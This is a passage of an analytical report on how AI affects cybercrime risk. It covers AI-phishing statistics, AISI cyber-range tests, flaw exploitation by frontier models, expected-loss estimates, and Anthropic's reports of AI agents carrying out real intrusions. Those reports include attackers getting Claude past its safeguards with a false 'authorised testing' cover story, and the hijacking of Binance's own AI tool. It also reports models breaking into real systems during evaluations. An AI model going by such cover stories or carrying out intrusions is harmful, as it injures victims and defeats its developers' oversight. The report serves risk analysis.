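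Careless attackers, such as VoidLink's developer, are also over-represented among known cases, so the sceptics' short list of clumsy cases is weak evidence that AI has changed little.

### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that "AI-enabled" attackers carried out 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks, or 80.83%. The estimate spread widely in 2025 before anyone examined it closely. Two people at MIT's business school and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company, wrote the paper.

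The paper listed eight ransomware groups as AI users, and the attacks by those groups add up to exactly 2,272, including 815 by LockBit. The count was not limited to attacks in which someone had found AI use. If one member of a group had once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, this method would count every attack by the group as the work of AI-enabled attackers.

The total of 2,811 attacks is just as strange. Another table in the paper lists yearly attacks by the same eight groups plus Play and Medusa, and its 2024 figures add up to exactly 2,811. The 80.83% therefore seems to be the eight groups' share of attacks by those ten groups, excluding attacks by any other gang. The table's heading describes all ten groups as associated with AI, which would make the figure 100%.

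There was little evidence that the eight groups used AI. Siegel and colleagues' paper cited CISA advisories for several of them, but Gooding (2025) found in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of those advisories mentions AI. For Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, the paper cited a web page warning that the group was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which doesn't show that it used AI in 2024. The most relevant citation, a Check Point report on AI-powered ransomware, was for FunkSec, whose 74 attacks made up only 2.6% of the total. The paper also presented the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks as examples of AI-powered attacks.

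The claim grew stronger as it spread. The body of the paper attributed the attacks to groups "utilizing AI", which describes the groups, but its summary said that AI "drives" 80% of attacks. According to The Register's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, a headline on the business school's blog then said that 80% of attacks "now use" AI. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks and that the figure wasn't theoretical.

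Security specialists objected to the paper in October 2025. Kevin Beaumont, a researcher who monitors many of the groups, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and denied that almost every major group used AI. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, said he laughed at the title and then laughed harder at the method. MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), a note in its place said the paper was being updated after "some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that its main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that somebody should find a way to measure it. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that the school gave its blog post a more neutral title.

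Siegel's two points are reasonable, but they amount to an admission that the paper hadn't measured what its title claimed. The withdrawal leaves the true share unknown and doesn't prove that ransomware groups make little use of AI.

### The December jump in AI phishing

Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing, published a more careful count. It found that for most of 2025, under 5% of the phishing emails its users reported each month were AI-generated (Baker and Cartier, 2026, *Phishing Trends Report*). The share jumped from 4% in November to 56% in December, then fell to 40% in January.

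Hoxhunt's analysts checked samples of the emails for signs of AI: emojis beside instructions, boxes with rounded corners, polished grammar, and tidy labels such as "Main Content" in the code that controls an email's layout. The labels are probably the best clue, because language models often add them and a criminal in a hurry usually wouldn't. But web designers use them too, and a criminal who copies a company's newsletter may copy its labels.

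The report's opening summary calls the emails "AI-generated", but its method section describes a search for emails "possibly" made with AI. SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026) gave 56% as the share of phishing attempts in general, but Hoxhunt had sampled only emails that got past its customers' filters and that somebody then reported. The November sample was smaller than the others, and Hoxhunt didn't give the size of any of them. If the November sample contained 50 emails, 4% would be two emails. However, the share had been similar or lower in earlier months, so chance in November can't explain the jump.

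Classifier errors probably can't explain the increase either. Hoxhunt's analysts flagged only 4% of emails in November, so they can't have been wrongly flagging much more than 4% of ordinary human-written phishing. Errors could have produced 56% in December only if the human-written emails had themselves changed, so something about the emails clearly changed that month.

Hoxhunt's count can't distinguish between hundreds of criminals independently starting to use AI and hundreds sending emails that one developer made with it. The second could happen because criminals often buy phishing kits, which are packages of ready-made emails and fake websites. If one developer used AI to design a new kit in November and hundreds of customers sent its emails in December, Hoxhunt would correctly find signs of AI in a large share of the messages, though only one person had used it. The emails in Hoxhunt's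 sample shared many design features, which fits this explanation. The fall in January also fits if the kit was partly seasonal, and fake offers and rewards were the most common theme.

Hoxhunt's figures are also hard to reconcile with Barracuda's. For the spring of 2025, Barracuda attributed half of spam and a seventh of business email compromise to AI, while Hoxhunt attributed less than 5% of reported phishing to it. The companies examined different emails, and Hoxhunt's search for emojis and tidy layout code would miss a plain message that AI had written well. Hoxhunt may therefore have undercounted AI-generated phishing for most of the year, then detected it when criminals began using AI for design as well as text.

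AI-written phishing can increase without raising the total amount of phishing. The *Phishing Activity Trends Reports* from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, count 853,244 attacks in the last quarter of 2025, 4% fewer than in the previous quarter. This is only a rough check, because one attack can involve any number of emails and a quarterly total can hide a busy December. The same data include a 136% rise in business email compromise aimed at wire transfers, which nobody has traced to AI.

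Baker and Cartier themselves play down the danger of the new emails, which they describe as more polished versions of familiar messages, with the same links and attachments. Attempts at automatic personalisation often failed, leaving a visible placeholder where the victim's details should have been.

### A forecast from 2022

Sceptics can also point to earlier predictions. Aksela, Marchal and colleagues (2022) wrote *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks*, a forecast for Finland's transport and communications agency, Traficom, published on 13 December, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. They thought that probably only advanced attackers such as states were using AI at the time, and expected it to spread to less skilled attackers within five years as conventional attacks became obsolete.

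Four years later, the first half of that prediction looks right. Low-level workers in scam compounds and small-time criminals on the forums use chatbots every day. But commercial chatbots became available to forum beginners and Russian intelligence officers on the same day, rather than spreading down from states as the forecast implied.

The second half of the forecast looks wrong because conventional attacks are thriving. Some of the most disruptive attacks of 2026 were on water controllers that attackers could reach over the internet. The forecast depended on defenders making old methods unprofitable, but too many organisations still have weak passwords and old software for that to happen.

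Aksela and colleagues also expected AI to make attacks both faster and stealthier. They were right about speed, judging by the AI-assisted theft of login details that Google saw completed in under six hours. But Google found that attackers using AI agents were giving up stealth to move faster. The five-year forecast runs until December 2027, so one year remains.

### The best reply to the sceptics

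The strongest reply to the sceptics is that much of their evidence is old and the technology is changing quickly. Picus analysed malware from 2024, and most of the forum discussions date from before 2026. By mid-2026, the official advisory about Siemens controllers and especially the files recovered from the Monterrey intruder provided direct evidence of AI doing technical work for attackers. Those files contained the AI-written scripts themselves, so nobody had to infer AI's role from stylistic clues such as emojis or a polite greeting.

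Anthropic likewise concluded from 832 cases that attackers were becoming more dangerous because they were using AI in the later stages of an attack, after they had got in. Guru and colleagues also question the usual practice of judging how dangerous an attacker is by technical sophistication or the number of techniques used. If a model can supply the techniques, a beginner's intrusion may look much like an expert's. Because of how the accounts were selected, the cases are a poor guide to how common such use is, but they refute the claim that attackers use AI only for emails and routine code.

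Another reply is that even if AI mostly saves time, the saved time can itself cause harm. In the German university test by Czybik and colleagues, the AI's personal emails were less convincing than the handwritten ones, but there were enough of them to get about 318 clicks. Writing all 3,177 by hand would have taken about 370 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work. Few criminals would spend that long, so most of those clicks wouldn't have happened without AI, even though spear phishing is an old method.

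How much harm the saved time causes depends on what else the criminal has to do. A fraudster who works 2,000 hours a year, and spends 20 hours preparing each fraud and 20 hours collecting and laundering the money, can commit 50 frauds a year. If AI halves the preparation time, the total rises to about 67. Even if AI did all the preparation, the total would be only 100. The increase would be smaller if several fraudsters were competing for the same victims, which is roughly what Hughes and colleagues saw in the most crowded forum businesses.

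Most of these objections don't weaken the sceptics' practical advice. If AI lets more people try default passwords on pump controllers, the water company has even more reason to change those passwords. The advice is least useful against frauds like the false timber invoice, which don't depend on weak passwords or old software.

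## The case that automated intrusion matters more than any of the three

People who put automated intrusion first agree with the sceptics that most attackers exploit old weaknesses, but they find this alarming. Millions of organisations have survived with old software and reused passwords because attackers didn't have time to target them all. If AI lets attackers reach many more of them, those weaknesses become more dangerous even if nobody invents a new method.

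Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made this argument in November 2026. He said the risk has grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing what they want.

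Whoever controls an AI system that can carry out a whole intrusion can use it to steal money, install malware or look for a route to a plant's industrial controllers. On this view, the growing availability of such systems matters more than the ranking of fraud, malware and sabotage, which are different things an intruder can do after getting in.

### Why one improvement feeds several kinds of attack

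In the invented plant attack described earlier, the four stages had success rates of 50%, 80%, 50% and 5%, for an overall chance of 1%. Suppose an AI agent raises the chances of getting in, staying and reaching the controllers to 80%, 90% and 80%, but lacks knowledge of pumps, so the last stage stays at 5%. The overall chance rises to 2.9%. A thief who wants customer records from the same kind of network might succeed at the last stage 90% of the time, and the agent would raise that thief's overall chance from 18% to 52%. Both attacks become almost three times as likely to succeed because the agent improves the three stages they share.

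Automated intrusion doesn't directly help with the false timber invoice, which can be sent without breaking into anything. But a fraudster who has broken into the timber supplier's mailbox can send the new bank details from the supplier's own address, in the middle of an existing conversation. Easier intrusion makes that version of the fraud more common.

Automated intrusion could also make defences against phishing less useful. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat phishing and software flaws as alternative ways into a network:

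chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − v)

Here p is the chance that phishing works and v is the chance that exploiting a flaw works. Suppose p is 50% and v is 10%, so an attacker who tries both gets in 55% of the time. Staff training that cuts p to 20% would reduce this to 28%. Now suppose AI has raised v to 60%. The attacker gets in 80% of the time, and the same training only reduces this to 68%, because the attacker can now usually get in by exploiting a flaw.

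### A 32-step attack on a company network

The best-known test of automated intrusion is another of AISI's cyber ranges, "The Last Ones" (Folkerts et al., 2026), which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and works alone. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

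No model had completed the attack before April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 of the 32 steps. AISI then reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. A few weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 2 of 10 runs. In May, AISI published higher figures for both models, using a newer version of Mythos Preview.

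| Model | Full runs, first report | Full runs, May report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer version) |

Ten runs are too few to separate these scores. A model that finishes 3 runs out of 10 could easily finish 6 the next time by luck, and the difference between 2 and 3 means nothing. The change from no full runs by any model to several by two models is much harder to explain by chance.

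Long attacks also make progress look sudden. If one failure ended the run, a model that was 90% reliable at each step would complete all 32 steps only 3% of the time. At 95% it would finish 19% of runs, and at 99%, 72%. Real models can retry a failed step, so these figures are only a guide. But a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that usually does, and evaluators who count only complete attacks get little warning of this.

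AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens could expect to do better.

Like the cooling-tower range, this one has no active defenders, and AISI said it could not tell from the test whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Anterola and colleagues call the range the best public stand-in for this kind of ability but say it does not directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

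### The models of autumn 2026

AISI answered part of this objection by building harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls. Its designers did not plan a route through it, whereas in The Last Ones they arranged the weaknesses into a chain for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

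GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). That result is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be very high. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The budget of an OC1 operation would pay for 20 such runs.

Zero Energy still had no security team watching it, and Thesis9 notes that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Both problems make the network easier to attack than a real one with the same controls. Neither explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, unless the mistake affected only the later tests.

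OpenAI's safeguards were also switched off, so the result describes what the models can do without the restrictions placed on the public version. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who needs only one answer can keep trying until a request gets through, but running a whole intrusion takes hundreds of answers, and each refused request gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account.

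Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In its FrontierCyber tests, models try to break real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are evidently only a rough guide to how difficult the challenges are for AI. In a separate set of tests that require a complete attack, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27%.

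The best public models can therefore take over an unwatched network with reasonable security nearly every time, but they fail against the toughest real products. Many small companies, councils and water utilities are closer to the unwatched network than to those products. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and urged organisations to reconsider their risk assessments.

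### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company said the model had found and exploited zero-day flaws (those a product's makers don't yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, reports that the model had also combined several flaws into single attacks.

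Anthropic gave access to the model to a small group of major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. If it had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have started looking for such flaws on the same day as the companies that have to repair them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research group IAPS, describes the programme as a way to reduce the risks of broad access and urges governments to treat such models as a national security risk.

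Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many tests and that GPT-5.5's release had caused no disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. A model might find a flaw by reading a program's code and noticing a mistake in how it handles memory, but to exploit the flaw, it has to work out an input that turns the mistake into control of the machine.

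Epoch AI found a clear jump in models' ability to exploit flaws. It combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of that trend. Part of the dispute arose because people compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good, and used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

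The evidence on finding flaws was more ambiguous. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Cheaper models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. One security company claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked data-transfer software, and reported four problems that weren't real. Curl's maintainers had already used other AI tools on it.

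Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which saves human experts time.

The jump in AI's ability to exploit flaws is probably the more worrying result for most victims. When a software company publishes a patch, it also reveals that the flaw exists, and customers are exposed until they install the patch. If attackers used to need three weeks to write a working exploit and now need a day, a customer who installs updates within a week is no longer safe. A plant that waits months for a planned outage to install them was already vulnerable to skilled attackers, but far more people may now be able to attack it.

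### Two accounts from Anthropic

Anthropic has published two of the best-known accounts of AI carrying out real intrusions. Jackson and colleagues summarise both.

In the first, from August 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. The criminal gave the agent some preferences and a cover story. The agent then scanned thousands of remote-access systems, broke into networks, collected passwords, wrote malware and stole sensitive data. It also wrote a ransom note for each victim, with demands of up to $500,000.

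The case is weak evidence of how much money was lost, because victims may not have paid what was demanded. It is better evidence of how many victims one person can handle. Each target needed its own research, break-in and threat, work that used to require a gang.

The second account, from November 2025, is much more disputed. Anthropic said that a Chinese state group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to spy on technology companies, government agencies and others. It said AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work, including finding flaws, moving through networks and extracting data. The operators had persuaded Claude that it was doing authorised security testing. Anthropic said the group had about 30 targets and broke into a small number of them.

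If Anthropic's figure of 80–90% is right, a spy agency could run five to ten times as many operations with the same staff, because its people would do only a fifth to a tenth of the work themselves. This assumes that the percentage measures working time, which Anthropic didn't establish.

Security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that other defenders could use to check the story or look for the same intruders. They also noted that the attackers had used ordinary, freely available tools and had failed against most of their targets. Some critics thought the company was advertising its product or lobbying for regulation. Anthropic's announcement also seriously misstated the request rate as thousands per second. The company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

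Some of these objections have reasonable replies. Anthropic could read the attackers' instructions to Claude, so it had better evidence of AI's role than a victim would. It also volunteered that Claude had invented passwords that didn't work and had presented public information as secret discoveries, which an advertisement would have little reason to include. Those failures matter less if each attempt takes little money or effort. The use of ordinary tools doesn't count against automation either, because the novelty Anthropic claimed was that Claude operated them.

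Nobody outside the company has been able to confirm the 80–90% figure, and the replies don't change that, but later evidence makes the general account more believable. Claude did most of the technical work at Monterrey, and the AISI ranges show that 2026 models can carry out every stage after the first foothold. The 2025 models were weaker, which fits an operation that made many mistakes and succeeded only occasionally.

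### What has happened since

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, with no criminal involved. In most cases they used simple methods, such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents partly answer the objection that success on a simulated network proves nothing about real ones, but they don't show how the models would have done against an alert security team.

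For most of the year, the feared wave of attacks did not appear. By late September, software makers had been issuing patches at a record rate for months, but Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. Horne's warning in early November included the same qualification. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had been attacked with agent software originally written for authorised security testing. One such program was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission.

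Some of these attackers may have switched to AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway. The NCSC also said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new ability. This supports the part of the argument about AI carrying out intrusions more than the part about AI discovering flaws. The attackers the NCSC describes are using AI to exploit a backlog of known weaknesses, as Horne expected.

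### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. That is twice the total losses from business email compromise reported to the FBI for 2025. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to Futurism's report on Binance's investigation, the attack involved months of preparation, sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

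This theft could fit more than one category. The job interviews were deception, so it could count as phishing and fraud. The long preparation resembles the patient campaigns that worry people who rank persistent malware first, although an attacker can prepare for months without having hidden access. Industrial controllers are the only category it clearly doesn't fit. Adding $6.3 billion to any one category would change the ranking without showing which defence had failed.

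The theft is a weaker example of automated intrusion than its size suggests. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the AI tool was the only new element and that every other step could have happened without AI. The tool also belonged to Binance, so the attackers didn't need a powerful model of their own.

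Segal's point complicates the idea of controlling automated intrusion by controlling the strongest models. An AI assistant is useful to a company because it can read files, use accounts and take actions, and anyone who hijacks it may be able to do the same. Keeping Mythos Preview away from criminals would not have protected Binance's tool. The Binance case fits the common-cause argument only if the cause is broadened to include the AI that companies give access to their own systems.

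### Models that anyone can download

Restricting access works only while nobody else offers a similar model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber attacks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Users can often undo the training that makes an open model refuse requests.

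Open models are also cheap. A full-length run on AISI's corporate range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two both open Chinese models. Neither open model came close to finishing the attack, but a criminal with thousands of possible targets can tolerate a low success rate. If a run cost $1.19 and one in a hundred worked, each successful break-in would cost $119.

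The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, to make it less useful to attackers. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That doubled its failure rate, but it still scored far above its predecessor's 33%. Most of the skill evidently came from general ability in programming and reasoning, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

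Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's files in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Keeping the strongest models closed therefore gave defenders a head start of about five months over anyone who could download Kimi. That is long enough for a large software company to fix its products, but many of its customers won't have installed the fixes by then.

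### Whether a common cause settles the priorities

The main objection is that defenders still have to choose between effects, even if the effects share a cause. The multiplication that supports this view also shows why. If AI multiplies the expected harm from every kind of intrusion by the same factor k, then

uplift = (k − 1) × baseline

and the kind of intrusion with the largest baseline also gets the largest uplift. Suppose data theft costs a region $10 million a year and sabotage costs it $1 million. An agent that makes both 2.9 times as likely to succeed adds $19 million of theft and $1.9 million of sabotage. Theft was ten times as costly before and is ten times as costly afterwards.

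Supporters can answer that k will differ in practice. It is 1 for frauds that need no intrusion, so those frauds rank lower by uplift, and it could be especially high for attacks that used to need a large team. But that argument again requires comparing the effects one at a time.

Knowing the common cause helps some decision-makers more than others. An AI company choosing whether to release a model can't know whether its users will steal records or stop pumps, and a limit on automated intrusion would cover both. Governments deciding which abilities to test for are in a similar position. A water company with one technician and 40 overdue updates gets less help. Every update would make automated intrusion harder, but the technician still has to decide whether to start with the payroll server or the computer that controls the pumps.

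## Average loss or worst case

The top threat is fraud when ranked by average yearly loss and industrial sabotage when ranked by the worst plausible event. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the fear behind the worst-case ranking as a cyberattack that could shut down hospitals, black out cities and disrupt core government systems.

A correct average already includes disasters, weighted by their probability. A 1% yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster adds $5 billion to the average yearly loss. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether published averages give disasters the right weight, which is a factual question. The rest is about values, since some people would much rather lose $5 billion a year in small thefts than run a 1% yearly risk of losing $500 billion at once.

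### What cybercrime costs now

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That interval is wide, but it is narrower than the range of earlier estimates the paper reviewed, which ran from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars.

The total combines about $200 billion lost by businesses and public bodies, $200 billion lost by individuals, and $100 billion spent on defence. The business figure shows how much guesswork is involved. It starts with a British government survey in which 43% of firms had suffered a breach or attack in the past year. About 16% of those firms came to some harm, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Spread over all firms, that is about $726 each. The researchers multiplied this by three to allow for other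 incidents, by 1.4 million firms, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's. They rounded the result, roughly $180 billion, to $200 billion. They admit that the factor of three is a subjective judgement. The survey also had cost figures from fewer than 80 large firms, so one giant company could have shifted the average.

The $500 billion estimate covers stolen money, cleanup costs and spending on defence. It mostly leaves out lost sales, interrupted public services, deaths and the value of stolen designs, which are harder to measure. Most of the harm from fraud is the stolen money, but most of the harm from shutting off a town's water is the interruption, and most of the harm from espionage is the loss of secrets. Comparisons based on this estimate will therefore tend to understate sabotage and espionage.

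### Nine scenarios

In a December 2025 study, Murray and colleagues tried to estimate how much AI adds to the average loss. They wrote nine attack scenarios, ranging from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state, and assigned a baseline value to each factor in the expected-harm formula.

To estimate how AI would change those numbers, they used two public tests of hacking ability: Cybench, which consists of security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. They picked tasks of increasing difficulty from each test and asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI able to solve a given task and all the easier ones. The experts then had to estimate how many attackers there would be and how likely each step would be to succeed.

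Nine human experts answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. They gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. The process was slow because the scenario required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

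The researchers combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. The results show how widely the yearly loss could vary, and their mean is the expected loss.

| Operation level | Scenario | Effect of 2025 AI on expected yearly loss |
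|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and invoice fraud | Largest relative increase |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Increase, with more attacks but no better chance of success |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Increase |
| OC3 | Flooding a company's website with traffic | Increase |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a smaller firm | Increase, with more attackers and more successes |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large firm | Decrease |
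| OC4 | Sabotage of a smaller electricity company | Increase |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large electricity company | Increase |
| OC5 | Espionage with malware that changes its form | Decrease |

The two decreases seem to weaken the case for ranking persistent malware first, because the espionage scenario is the closest of the nine to that threat. In the simulated experts' answers, AI tools of the time would hinder very skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. That is plausible, but Murray and colleagues also found a flaw in the answers. Where the baseline allowed for rare, very large values, their range was often narrower, which lowered the average.

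An invented example shows how strong that effect can be. Suppose a theft of secrets usually costs $10 million but has a 5% chance of costing $1 billion. The average is about $60 million. If a simulated expert raises the usual cost to $12 million to account for AI but leaves out the rare case, its estimate of the average falls by four-fifths, even though the adjustment was supposed to show AI making things worse.

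Human experts might have found an increase in all nine scenarios. Ransomware against smaller firms was the only scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed. The humans predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

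The phishing result also needs caution because, as the researchers acknowledge, neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether an AI can deceive anyone. The simulated experts ranked phishing first because of AI's known ability to research people and write personalized emails. That ranking is probably right, but the benchmark scores provide little support for it.

For sabotage, the researchers compared a regional electricity company with about 500,000 customers and one with 7 to 9 million. A successful attack would cut power for hours or days to tens of thousands of people in the smaller case and about a million in the larger. Better AI drew proportionally more attackers to the large company, but successful attacks increased more at the small one. In the simulated experts' estimates, 2025 models couldn't help much with the sophisticated exploits needed against a large company, but a model able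 to solve every benchmark task probably could. By July 2026, the best score on Cybench was about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues, so on at least one of the two tests, today's models are closer to that hypothetical model than to the 2025 ones.

Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their study also provides little information about disasters, because they asked experts for an average and a range around it. Damage per attack is probably catastrophic in rare cases, which people find hard to estimate that way. The researchers suggest modelling those cases separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount.

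### Where $49.65 billion comes from

Anterola and colleagues put a dollar figure on the harm AI adds worldwide. They divided the $500 billion baseline among ten kinds of attack, then estimated how many extra attempts there would be if everyone had access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, and how often those attempts would succeed.

| Kind of attack | Baseline loss per year | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Loss added by AI |
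|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for logins | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.20 billion |
| Mass-market malware | $40 billion | 15% | 12% | $7.20 billion |
| Business email compromise | $85 billion | 15% | 20% | $15.00 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | $55 billion | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | 10% | 60% | $18.00 billion |
| Unknown flaws and attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | 5% | 1% | $0.24 billion |
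| Disruption of critical infrastructure | $18 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $0.01 billion |
| National-scale compromise | $12 billion | 2% | 0.1% | Under $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.90 billion |

The first four rows add up to $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total. The researchers describe them as phishing, business email compromise and commodity malware, though they also include ransomware against small firms. Phishing and business email compromise alone come to $34.2 billion, about half the total. Espionage has no row of its own, so the table can't be used to rank long-term hidden access.

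On these figures, AI adds thousands of times more harm through phishing than through attacks on infrastructure. AI adds 16 million phishing attempts to a baseline of 80 million a year. About 12% of the added attempts succeed, and each success costs $10,000, so the added harm is $19.2 billion. For infrastructure, AI adds 1.2 attempts to a baseline of 60. Each has a 0.2% chance of success, and a success does $3 billion of damage, so the expected added harm is $7.2 million.

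The infrastructure figure is so small because Anterola and colleagues count only the extra attempts that AI causes. They reason that AI will draw less skilled people into the hardest attacks and that nearly all of them will fail. Their estimate assumes no gain for skilled attackers who were already trying. If AI raised the success rate of the original 60 attempts from 10% to 11%, it would add $1.8 billion a year, 250 times the infrastructure figure. The same change would also increase the phishing total, but by a much smaller factor.

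The baseline for infrastructure looks odd too. Sixty attempts a year with a 10% success rate imply six successful $3 billion attacks a year, far more than the public record shows. There is also no row for low-cost stoppages like those at American water utilities in the summer of 2026.

The researchers disclose most of this. They chose the inputs to illustrate the method and adjusted the baseline rows until they added up to $500 billion. They call the dominance of the cheap, common attacks "a modelling choice rather than an independent finding". The 73% therefore reflects their assumptions and isn't evidence that phishing causes most of the harm. It also isn't independent support for the results of Murray and colleagues, because it borrows their method.

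The model also assumes that defenders get no help from AI. This probably overstates the harm most for phishing and common malware, since large email and security companies already use AI against them. If such defences cancelled half of the $49.65 billion, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to about $43.1 billion. If they cancelled all of it, $18.25 billion would remain, nearly all from ransomware and data theft at large firms.

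### How likely a disaster would have to be

The $49.65 billion is still useful for a calculation in reverse. Instead of guessing the probability of a disaster, one can ask how probable it would have to be to matter as much as the everyday attacks:

extra disasters per year = $49.65 billion ÷ cost of one disaster

To match the average yearly loss from everyday attacks, AI would have to raise the yearly probability of a $500 billion infrastructure disaster by 0.099, or about ten percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. For a disaster costing $50 billion, the required increase is 0.993, so AI would have to cause about one extra disaster every year. Loss estimates for WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, go no higher than about $10 billion, and it would take five extra events of that size every year to match the everyday attacks.

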